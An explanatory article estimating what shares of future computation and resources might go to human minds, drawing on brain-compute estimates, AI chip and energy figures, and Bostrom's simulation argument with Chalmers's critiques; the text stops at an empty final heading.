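# How much of an AI-dominated future would go to humans: shares of computation and of resources

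## What is being counted

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a world in which machines do most of the thinking and use most of the energy. The human share of such a world can be counted in two ways. The compute share of human minds is the fraction of all computer operations in some period that would run human minds. The human resource share is the fraction of all energy, matter or wealth that humans would own or use. Nobody has measured either share, so the evidence is indirect. It ranges from physicists' calculations of what it takes to run a mind to economists' models of who ends up owning the machines.

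Either share can be large while the other is zero. Suppose humans keep half of the world's computers and use them to design drugs, render films and run companies. Their resource share is large, but the compute share of human minds is zero because a living brain is not a computer and its activity isn't counted. Now suppose that AIs own everything and one of them runs ten billion human minds for research. Those minds may account for a large share of computation even though they own nothing.

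Even the resource share is ambiguous, because humans can use resources they don't own. A tenant of an AI-run company occupies land and uses energy there, but doesn't own the land.

### Five uses of computation

The phrase "simulates humans" can refer to very different activities. The most demanding is emulating a particular human, which means running a program (called an upload, or em) that reproduces the working of that person's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation, which produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail, from simulation, which only has to get the outputs right.

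Their example is a language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a memory, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

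No one has emulated a human. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it have been fully proofread.

A computer could also run human-type minds that aren't copies of any particular person. For example, a developer might vary a generic model of a human brain and let the resulting people grow up in a virtual town. Simulated humans are human-type minds that run on a computer, whatever world they live in. The term covers both these people and emulations of particular humans, provided that they have minds at all.

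Playing a human-like persona, which may or may not have a mind behind it, is a looser use that already happens on a large scale. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an account of how this works in today's chatbots. On this account, a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and doing that well requires modeling the people and characters in it. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. It can still show human traits from the text. For example, one Claude model that ran a vending-machine business wrote to a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The three researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, are unsure how complete this account is.

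Statistical models can predict human behaviour without containing minds. For example, a regression can estimate how much a carbon tax would reduce driving among millions of people without simulating any of them. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) contrasts such models, which capture past correlations, with newer ones in which language models stand in for the people making the decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tuned a language model on data from psychology experiments to predict participants' choices. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes the ambition behind such work, to "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language", and notes that it has drawn pointed criticism. Here "simulate" means little more than "predict". Binz and colleagues took good predictions as a sign that the model's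 workings resemble human cognition, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical doubts about that inference.

Everything else is the remaining use: weather forecasts, payroll, video compression, and whatever reasoning AIs do that imitates no one.

These uses overlap. Simile, a start-up valued at $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*), builds AI "twins" of real consumers for companies to survey. This sounds like emulation, but each twin copies what a particular person says, not how their brain works. Such twins may not yet do even that well. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the individuals behind them. Persona-playing also overlaps with everything else. When a programmer asks a chatbot to fix a bug, the same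 operations play the Assistant and repair software. Nearly all chatbot traffic is persona-playing if sorted by character, but most of it may belong under everything else if sorted by purpose.

How much this matters is easiest to see with figures. The shares below are invented.

| Use of computation | Example | Invented share of operations | Total if "simulates humans" reaches down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
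| Emulating a particular human | An upload of a named person | 1% | 1% |
| Running other human-type minds | Newly made people in a virtual town | 2% | 3% |
| Playing a human-like persona | A chatbot companion | 20% | 23% |
| Modelling behaviour statistically | A forecast of how drivers respond to a tax | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else | A weather forecast | 72% | not applicable |

The same world therefore devotes 1% or 28% of its computing to simulating humans, depending on how "simulating" is defined. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction, the figure could also be 25%, since they would count imitations but not emulations. Human minds, in the strict sense, account for 3% of computing, and that share rises only if some personas turn out to have human-type minds.

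### Shares of what

A share also needs a total, and there are at least six to choose from: computing operations, energy, matter, wealth, the number of minds, and welfare capacity, which is how much well-being or suffering a mind or population of minds can have.

A party's share of computation can differ greatly from its share of matter, because some computers perform far more operations per kilogram than others. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001) cites two figures that illustrate this. Robert Bradbury estimates 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. The physicist Seth Lloyd gives an upper bound of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a computer that weighs one kilogram. At that limit, the owner of the kilogram would have 500 million times as much computation as the owner of Bradbury's planet. Nobody has a design that reaches Lloyd's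 limit, but ordinary differences in efficiency have the same effect on a smaller scale. For example, a data centre with newer chips can do more computing than another that draws the same power.

A count of energy includes food, heating and travel, which make up most of a living human's energy use but don't appear in a count of operations. Wealth also depends on prices. If computing became very cheap while land stayed scarce, people who owned land but no computers could hold much of the world's wealth while carrying out almost none of its operations.

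Counting minds requires deciding what makes one mind. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) describes a single model, running on a single cluster of chips, that provides the conversation for a hundred virtual friends. This could be one mind or a hundred, and Shiller, counting from the user's side, gets a hundred. Shiller notes that counting basic operations avoids this problem but requires knowing what a given number of operations amounts to and how much of the time the machines are busy. When Caviola and Saad (2025) designed the expert survey for *Futures with Digital Minds*, they looked for a rule for telling digital minds apart, found none suitable, and did not include one.

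Speed complicates the count further. An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a living brain is one mind at any moment, but in each calendar year it uses about a thousand times as many operations as an emulation running at human speed, and it lives through a thousand years.

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a headline count of agents can far exceed the number that are ever run. Its subtitle describes simulating the world with 8.3 billion persona agents, about one for every person alive. The project built 8.3 billion records, each a profile that draws on a list of 1,290 attributes such as age bracket, English proficiency and appetite for risk. A record becomes an agent only when someone pairs it with a language model and gives it a task. The main evaluation consisted of 18,189 trials, so even if every trial used a different record, only about two in a million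 records were used. The simulated population is about as large as the living one if we count records but tiny if we count operations, and no one has shown that it contains a single mind.

Of all the measures, welfare capacity can diverge most from resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes these "super-beneficiaries", which would turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. A population of them could have most of the world's welfare capacity while using 1% of its energy, even if humans had the other 99%.

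### Owners and what they run

The compute share and the resource share do connect at one point, because every computer has an owner and the owner decides, or lets someone else decide, what it runs. Let *s* be the fraction of all computing that a given owner holds, and *f* the fraction of that owner's computing which goes to running human minds. Multiply the two for each owner and add up the results:

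compute share of human minds = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

This is only bookkeeping. It holds exactly when *s* refers to operations that the machines actually carry out, so idle chips are not counted. Whatever a customer runs on rented machines counts towards the owner's *f*.

In an invented example, humans own 10% of all computing and spend half of it on human minds, perhaps on uploads of themselves and their relatives. AIs own the other 90% and spend 1% of it on human minds. Human minds then use 0.10 × 0.50, or 5% of all computing, on human-owned machines and 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%, on AI-owned machines. The compute share of human minds is therefore 5.9%, although humans own 10% of all computing.

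If the human holding shrinks a hundredfold, to 0.1%, and spending habits stay the same, the human contribution falls to 0.05%, the AI contribution rises to just under 1%, and the total is about 1.05%. Ownership has fallen by a factor of 100 but the compute share by a factor of less than six, because nearly all the human minds now run on machines that AIs own. The compute share then depends almost entirely on the preferences of the AIs. If they spent 10% on human minds instead of 1%, it would be about 10%, and if they spent nothing, it would be 0.05%.

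If uploads can own property, the definition of "humans" determines whether their computers count as human-owned. Counting uploads as human owners changes the human share of resources but not the share of computation.

### Whether a computer can run a mind

All of this assumes that a human mind can run on a computer. Philosophers call this assumption substrate-independence. It holds that having a mind depends on how a process is organised, and that silicon could support that organisation as well as living tissue does. Bostrom needs only a weak version, on which copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron, would be enough to produce experience. Behaving like a human may not be enough, so the weak version covers emulations but leaves open whether personas have experience.

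A common argument that experience does not depend on biology starts with a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person's thinking and behaviour stay the same. If experience depended on biology, it would have to fade out during the replacement while the thinking continued, and many philosophers find that hard to believe. Sceptics answer that experience may not follow function so closely. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) finds that computational functionalism, the theory that mental states are computational roles, depends on three claims that people can dispute separately. One is that the physical Church–Turing thesis holds for the brain, meaning roughly that a computer could compute whatever the brain's physics does.

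*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes the strongest objection about the material to come from integrated information theory. The theory holds that consciousness depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, so two machines could compute the same thing while only one of them is conscious. The paper replies that the objector still has to say what the brain's material contributes, and that the difference in material is not decisive if another medium can contribute the same thing.

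Some objections to machine consciousness would increase the computation a digital mind needs without ruling such minds out. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses the objection that neuroscientists pay too much attention to the firing of neurons and too little to the rest of the brain's activity. On one reading, this only narrows the range of programs that could be conscious. An emulator would then have to model more of the brain, and each mind would probably need more operations. On another reading, the underlying chemistry itself matters, and an ordinary computer may never be conscious.

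Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, 66 of whom estimated the probability that computers can in principle have subjective experience. The median estimate was 90%. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who already find digital minds plausible, so the figure is better evidence that experts take the idea seriously than that it is 90% likely to be true.

If substrate-independence is false for digital computers, *f* is zero for every owner, and so is the compute share of human minds. Emulation programs could still exist and use a great deal of power. They might hold jobs, remember childhoods and claim to be conscious, but they would have no experiences. The computation share could then measure only behaviour, as the fraction of operations that goes to programs that reproduce or imitate people. The resource share would not change, since living humans can own land,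 energy and computers whether or not anything running on the computers is conscious.

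## What humans cost in energy and computation

A living human uses about 100 watts, of which the brain takes about 20. For 8 billion people, that is 800 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) for whole bodies, including 160 GW for brains. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the idea that an AI able to harvest stars could keep everyone alive with a tiny share of its energy. The size of that share depends on what people need besides calories.

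| What humans get | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the sunlight that reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for 8 billion brains, at 20 W each | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Energy for 8 billion bodies, at 100 W each | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Roughly what the world's people and industries use now | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

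The bottom row is about a million times the top one. It is still only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. (The page on preserving humans gives this ratio correctly but also prints it as 0.0000045 percent, which is a hundred times too high.)

The 100 watts in the second row is the energy in one person's food. Growing that food takes far more energy, because crops store only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them. Assuming farmland turns 0.5% of its sunlight into food that people eat, each person would need 20,000 watts of sunlight. Eight billion people would need 1.6 × 10¹⁴ watts, eight times the world's current energy use. Farms also need rain and tolerable temperatures, which depend on the sunlight that falls on oceans, forests and deserts, so keeping Earth as it is takes all the power in the bottom row.

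Humans could live on less energy. In sealed habitats with crops grown under lamps, or with food made in factories, their energy use might be closer to the figure in the third row. But they would be living in something like a space station, and an estimate of 800 GW for preserving humanity leaves out the energy needed even for that.

Letting Earth keep the sunlight in the bottom row would also take engineering work. Suppose an AI civilization surrounds the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap left for sunlight would drift out of line unless the builders made it follow the planet. The collectors' waste heat would also overheat Earth unless the builders directed it elsewhere. The page on preserving humans describes both problems as probably solvable with effort.

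The last column of the table applies as long as AIs stay on Earth, where their economy would draw on the same sunlight as farms and weather. The food energy of 8 billion people equals five millionths of that sunlight, but keeping the planet unshaded requires all of it. Human needs look negligible in every row only after AIs have spread into space.

### What it takes to match a brain

Computation is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which of the brain's activities a computer would have to reproduce. Bostrom cites two estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec took the computation needed to imitate contrast enhancement in the retina, which researchers understood well enough to reproduce, and scaled it up to the whole brain, getting about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Bostrom's own earlier estimate multiplied the number of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other,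 by how often they fire, and got 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The second method's result depends heavily on its assumptions. In round numbers, the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. If each synapse passes 100 signals a second and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. If each synapse passes only one signal a second, the total is 10¹⁴. If modelling each of those signals properly takes 100 operations instead of one, the total is 10¹⁶ again.

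Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. He measured computation in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) performed per second. His "mechanistic" method, which resembles Bostrom's, estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith finds estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by this method plausible, and thinks the arguments for a figure below that range are stronger than those for one above it.

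The "functional" method is Moravec's. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain and partly because it is unclear how much computation full imitation of even the retina would take. Some newer deep neural network models of retinal neurons point to figures above the mechanistic range.

A third method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation that matters erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more of these operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed such limits. He only briefly discusses the fourth method, which is based on how much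 information moves around the brain, and he did not vet it.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts he happened to talk to may have leaned towards low figures.

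Two examples support that caution. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed interesting structure but didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. If neuroscientists can't yet explain a simple chip this way, they shouldn't be very confident about which details of a brain are dispensable.

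Carlsmith's figures are for performing tasks such as writing software or reviewing a scientific paper. A program might match a person at these without containing a human-type mind, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could be enough for an AI worker but too little for a human emulation. Bostrom allows that an emulation might have to simulate the internal workings of synapses and of the branches on which neurons receive signals, which would take more computation. But he also expects some reductions, because the brain probably has a lot of redundancy to make up for its noisy and unreliable parts, and a computer could do without that redundancy.

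A simulated human also needs surroundings. Bostrom expects these to take less computation than the brains, since the computer only has to supply enough detail that the inhabitants notice nothing odd. It could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, for example, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when someone uses one.

### Eight billion brains on today's chips

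Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 AI chips by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so the equivalent of between 12 and 16 million was probably in operation.

Comparing the chips with brains requires converting the number of chips into operations per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, gives the H100 a rating of about 15,800. This rating is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, so with 8-bit numbers the chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Twenty million of them perform 4 × 10²². The table compares that total with what 8 billion brains would need, and does the same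 for the planetary-mass computer of 10⁴² operations per second that Bostrom takes from Bradbury.

| Operations per second for one brain | Basis | For 8 billion brains | Share of the planetary-mass computer | Part that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the mechanistic range | 8 × 10²² | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 50% |
| 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5% |
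| 10¹⁵ | Probably enough for the brain's tasks | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.5% |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the synapse counts | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.005% |
| 10²¹ | Less than a 10% chance of needing more | 8 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0000005% |

If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have the computing power of about 40 million brains, and those in operation have that of 24 to 32 million. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the chips in operation equal at most 320,000 brains.

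The comparison overstates what chips do in practice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts peak 8-bit operations, which it calls an imperfect proxy because chips in real use often fall short of their specifications. Memory can also limit a computation before arithmetic speed does. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

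The total is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the chips in operation would match 8 billion human brains around the end of 2031 if each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or around the end of 2036 if each performs 10¹⁷. This growth may not last, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026.

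Measured by power, machines are much closer to human brains. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips of each type by the chip's maximum power draw, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and networking. By this estimate, running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. That is nearly a fifth of the 160 GW that human brains use, but less than 4% of what human bodies use. Actual consumption is lower, since not every chip is installed and few run at full load. But the estimate excludes data-centre servers that don't use AI chips.

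The chips would draw nearly 20% as much power as all human brains and, if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, do 0.5% as much computation. That makes the brain almost 40 times as efficient. Thirty gigawatts spread over 20 million H100-equivalents is 1,500 watts each, and each matches about two brains, so matching one brain takes about 750 watts, compared with the 20 watts a brain uses. The size of this gap depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. At 10¹³ operations a second, today's chips would already be more efficient than the brain, and at 10¹⁷ the brain would be nearly 4,000 times as efficient as the chips.

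### Brain-equivalents per person

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, has calculated how many AI systems or robots sunlight could power per person if computers became as efficient as brains. Roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of Earth's atmosphere, and harvesting 5% or 10% of that would yield at least a million watts for every person alive. A million watts could run either 50,000 brain-equivalents (AI systems that use as much power as a human brain, 20 watts, and think at least as well) or 10,000 human-size robots at 100 watts each.

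Such workers would not sleep, study or retire. Shulman values their time at about $100 an hour, the wage of skilled professionals today, for all 8,760 hours of the year, and gets more than $50 billion of labour a year for each living person. (At exactly $100 an hour, the total is $44 billion.) The figure illustrates how much labour there would be, but it is not a forecast of anyone's income, because the price of labour would fall if it were that plentiful.

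Shulman reckons that the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy as Earth receives. Scaling up a billionfold gives 50 trillion brain-equivalents per person. By the figures in the energy table, supplying that many to 8 billion people, at 20 watts per brain-equivalent, would use about 2% of the Sun's output.

The "per person" figures are totals divided by the number of people. They don't imply that anyone would receive 50,000 AI workers, or that the workers would resemble humans. Everyone could remain alive and well while human brains did a very small share of the world's thinking. That share would be about 0.002% with 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI for each human, and about one part in 50 trillion with 50 trillion.

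Bradbury's planetary-mass computer would perform 10⁴² operations per second. At the brain's efficiency, 10¹⁵ operations per second for 20 watts, it would need 2 × 10²⁸ watts, about 50 times the Sun's entire output. To run on the Sun alone, it would therefore have to be at least 50 times as efficient as a brain, or about 2,000 times as efficient as today's AI chips. Bostrom says that the 10⁴² figure assumes only nanotechnological designs that are already known, but nobody has built such a machine. Even if computers never became more efficient than brains, 8 billion simulated humans would take only 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output, the same share as in the top row of the energy table.

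### Cheap to keep, living or simulated

Whether a living human or a simulated one uses less power depends on whether we count only the body or include the sunlight that keeps Earth habitable. A body uses 100 watts. If 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough for a human mind, today's chips would need 750 watts to simulate one. But with sunlight included, each living person requires about 21 million watts. That would run nearly 30,000 simulated humans on today's chips, or about a million on computers as efficient as brains. An owner who wanted human minds and didn't care whether they had bodies would therefore have a strong reason to run them as programs.

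Either kind would take up only a tiny share of the resources of an owner that controlled the solar system. One billionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about twice the sunlight that Earth receives now. One billionth of a planetary-mass computer would run 10¹⁸ human minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, or more than 100 million for every person alive today.

However, an AI would not have a reason to support humans just because they need little energy. The page on preserving humans compares this to keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house, which anyone could do but almost nobody does. An AI could put the 800 GW to some other use, so it would have to prefer living humans to whatever else that power could achieve. The same goes for computation. The physical figures show how many human minds a given fraction *f* of an owner's computing would support, but not what *f* will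 be. An owner with no use for human minds can set it at zero, however little computing they need.

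## How a small share of computation could hold most human-type lives

The owner of a planetary-mass computer could use almost none of it for human minds and still run far more human lives than there have ever been on Earth. The compute share of human minds would be close to zero, but the share of human-type lives, meaning the fraction of lives that feel human from the inside that are simulated, would be close to one. Bostrom's simulation argument is the best-known attempt to estimate that fraction. People usually discuss it as a reason to think that we live in a simulation, but the short calculation at its core also applies to the future.

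### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom considers every civilization that reaches roughly our level of technology. He calls a civilization posthuman once it has most of the technology that physics and limited energy and materials allow, including the means to turn planets into computers. An ancestor simulation, in his calculation, reruns the mental lives of everyone who lived before that stage, in enough detail that the simulated people are conscious and can't tell their world from the original. The formula uses these quantities:

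- fₚ is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become posthuman.
- fᵢ is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, or that have members who want to and can afford to run many.
- Nᵢ is the average number of ancestor simulations that such an interested civilization runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.
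- fₛᵢₘ is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

Each civilization contributes, on average, H people who live outside any simulation. A fraction fₚ of civilizations become posthuman, a fraction fᵢ of those are interested, and each interested one runs Nᵢ simulations containing H people. The average number of simulated people per civilization is therefore fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ × H. Dividing this by the total number of people, simulated or not, gives

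fₛᵢₘ = fₚfᵢNᵢH / (fₚfᵢNᵢH + H) = fₚfᵢNᵢ / (fₚfᵢNᵢ + 1)

For example, suppose that 10 out of 1,000 civilizations become posthuman, and that only one of the 10 runs ancestor simulations, but it runs a million of them. There are then 1,000 original histories and a million simulated ones, so 99.9% of human-type lives are in simulations.

Bostrom expects Nᵢ to be enormous because posthuman computers would be so powerful. In that case, fₛᵢₘ is close to one unless fₚ or fᵢ is tiny. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. For example, if an interested civilization would run a billion simulations, then most human-type lives are simulated unless fewer than one civilization in a billion becomes posthuman and is interested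 in running them.

Bostrom then turns the fraction into a probability. If a fraction *x* of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing about your own experience bears on whether you do, he holds that you should be *x* confident that you do. He compares this to a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it and you haven't taken a test, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, even though the carriers all differ from one another.

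In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly between the three possibilities. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives a "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation but declines to name a number. He adds that many people accept the argument and find it obvious which possibility is true, but disagree about which one.

### From a share of computation to a share of lives

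How little computation this would take depends on how many operations one ancestor simulation needs. In his 2001 online text, Bostrom estimated 10³² to 10³⁵. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, by the number of seconds in a year, and by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. However, he counted 3 million seconds in a year when there are more than 30 million. He corrected this in the 2003 journal version and raised the estimate to 10³³ to 10³⁶. His corrected factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, so the published range is still about 15 times too low. He says that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much, and the calculation below supports this.

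A planetary-mass computer that performs 10⁴² operations per second would perform about 3 × 10⁴⁹ in a year. If its owner used one millionth of that output for ancestor simulations that take 10³⁵ operations each, it would complete about 300 million simulated human histories. If there were only one original history, more than 99.9999% of all human-type lives would be simulated, although the simulations would use only 0.0001% of the year's computation.

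The same conversion works for any machine. Let *c* be the fraction of the machine's operations that goes to ancestor simulations, *T* its total number of operations, and *K* the cost of one history. The machine completes *cT*/*K* histories, and with one original history outside,

share of human-type lives that are simulated = *cT* / (*cT* + *K*)

The table applies this to one year of the planetary-mass computer, first with the number of operations used in the example and then with 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, the top of the range calculated from Bostrom's corrected factors.

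| Compute share of human minds | Histories at 10³⁵ operations each | Simulated share of lives | Histories at 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations each | Simulated share of lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 316 million | 99.9999997% | 2.1 million | 99.99995% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 316,000 | 99.9997% | 2,100 | 99.95% |
| 10⁻¹² | 316 | 99.7% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.32 | 24% | 0.002 | 0.2% |

If each history took 150 times as much computation, the top rows would barely change. The increase matters only when the compute share is around a trillionth or less, because the machine then has time for only a few histories or part of one. Above that level, the share of lives is so close to one that we can infer almost nothing from it about the compute share.

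These figures cover only the computation for brains. Bostrom's FAQ mentions a 2025 paper by F. Vazza, who argues on astrophysical grounds that a simulation of our universe is nearly impossible. Bostrom replies that the simulators wouldn't need to simulate all of it. If he is wrong and simulating the surroundings takes a thousand times as much computation as simulating the brains, *K* rises a thousandfold and each share of computation supports a thousandth as many lives. A millionth of the machine's computation in a year would still be enough for at least 2,000 histories.

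It also makes little difference whether simulators run whole histories or smaller pieces. Bostrom considers simulations of a single person, in which everyone else has just enough detail to fool that person. Most simulated people would live in these only if there were about 100 billion times as many of them as ancestor simulations. But if simulating brains takes nearly all of the computation, a given number of operations supports about the same number of lives either way.

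### Running the calculation backwards

Now suppose that most of the planetary-mass computer's work is running human minds. Half of its output is 5 × 10⁴¹ operations per second. If each brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the computer would have to run 5 × 10²⁴ brains at once, more than 600 trillion times the number of people alive today. If each needs 10¹⁴, it would have to run a thousand times as many. Even the one-millionth share of compute in the example would run 10¹⁹ brains at once at 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain, or over a billion for every person now alive.

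Bostrom's argument works with far fewer than 5 × 10²⁴ brains, and it doesn't imply that most computation simulates humans. He stresses that posthumans could run huge numbers of ancestor simulations with a tiny fraction of their resources. If civilizations die out early, the planetary computers are never built. If nobody wants ancestor simulations, almost no computation goes to them. If almost all human-type lives are simulated, the share of computation used to simulate them could be a billionth or 90%. A forecaster who fully accepts the argument therefore still knows almost nothing about what share of future computation would go to human minds.

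### Chalmers's repairs

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, is broadly sympathetic to the argument but disputes several details of the formula, some of them minor. Not everyone who lived before the posthuman stage had experiences like ours, and many simulations would cover only a region or a few people. He thinks these corrections change the result by perhaps a couple of orders of magnitude, which would not matter if the margin is large enough. Simulated people could also have human-type experiences outside ancestor simulations, which would only raise fₛᵢₘ. In an infinite universe the fraction is undefined, but one can replace it with the proportion inside an ever-larger sphere, as Bostrom also suggests.

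More seriously, the formula leaves out unsimulated beings who come into existence after the posthuman stage. Posthumans might re-enact human history with living people on planets they had made habitable, or build robots that have human-type experiences in the ordinary physical world. If the owner in the example above also produced 300 million biological re-enactments of human history, only about half of all human-type lives would be simulated. The denominator therefore needs another term for these beings. Chalmers thinks physical resources give some reason to expect simulated people to outnumber them. The energy figures support this, since simulated humans could need far less power than living people on a planet like Earth. But posthumans might care more about having living people than about having many people, even if living people use more energy.

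The formula also assumes that civilizations that run simulations had as many people in their early history as those that don't. Suppose the one civilization in 1,000 that is interested in running simulations had only 100 million people before it became posthuman, while each of the others had a trillion. A million simulations of its past would contain 10¹⁴ people, compared with about 10¹⁵ outside simulations. Simulated people would then make up 9% of the total, but the formula would give 99.9%. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for the argument in 2011.

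Chalmers also finds a gap between Bostrom's premises and the conclusion. He calls anything that would prevent most humanlike beings from being simulated a "sim blocker". Bostrom's first premise is that either there are sim blockers or most humanlike beings are simulated. His second is that anyone who knew that most were simulated should be confident of being simulated too. It doesn't follow that either there are sim blockers or we should be confident that we are simulated, because most humanlike beings could be simulated without our having good reason to believe it, and then we would have no reason to be confident. The premises do imply that we should be highly confident in the whole statement "either there are sim blockers or we are simulated".

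Bostrom's two blockers are that civilizations die out first and that they choose not to run simulations. Chalmers sees no principled reason to stop there and adds four more: intelligent simulated beings may be impossible, conscious ones may be impossible, simulating them may take too much computing power, and simulators may deliberately make simulated people without consciousness. Bostrom rules out two of these by assuming that a computer can be conscious and that there will be enough computing power. Chalmers would rather include these possibilities in the conclusion, where readers can see them. In his version, we should be highly confident that we are simulated, or that humanlike simulated beings are impossible, or that they are possible but few humanlike beings outside simulations will create them.

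He also points out that humans might be the only humanlike beings in the galaxy. If so, only one civilization would have to fail to create simulated people, which is much easier to believe than a general law that civilizations die out or lose interest.

Other critics deny that the fraction of people who are simulated gives the probability that we are simulated. Some philosophers hold that a person who really sees a desk has evidence that a simulated person lacks. Chalmers responds by imagining a zoo where nine out of ten zebras are holograms. He argues that a visitor looking at a real zebra should still be 90% confident that it is a hologram.

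### Tomasik's guess at the compute share

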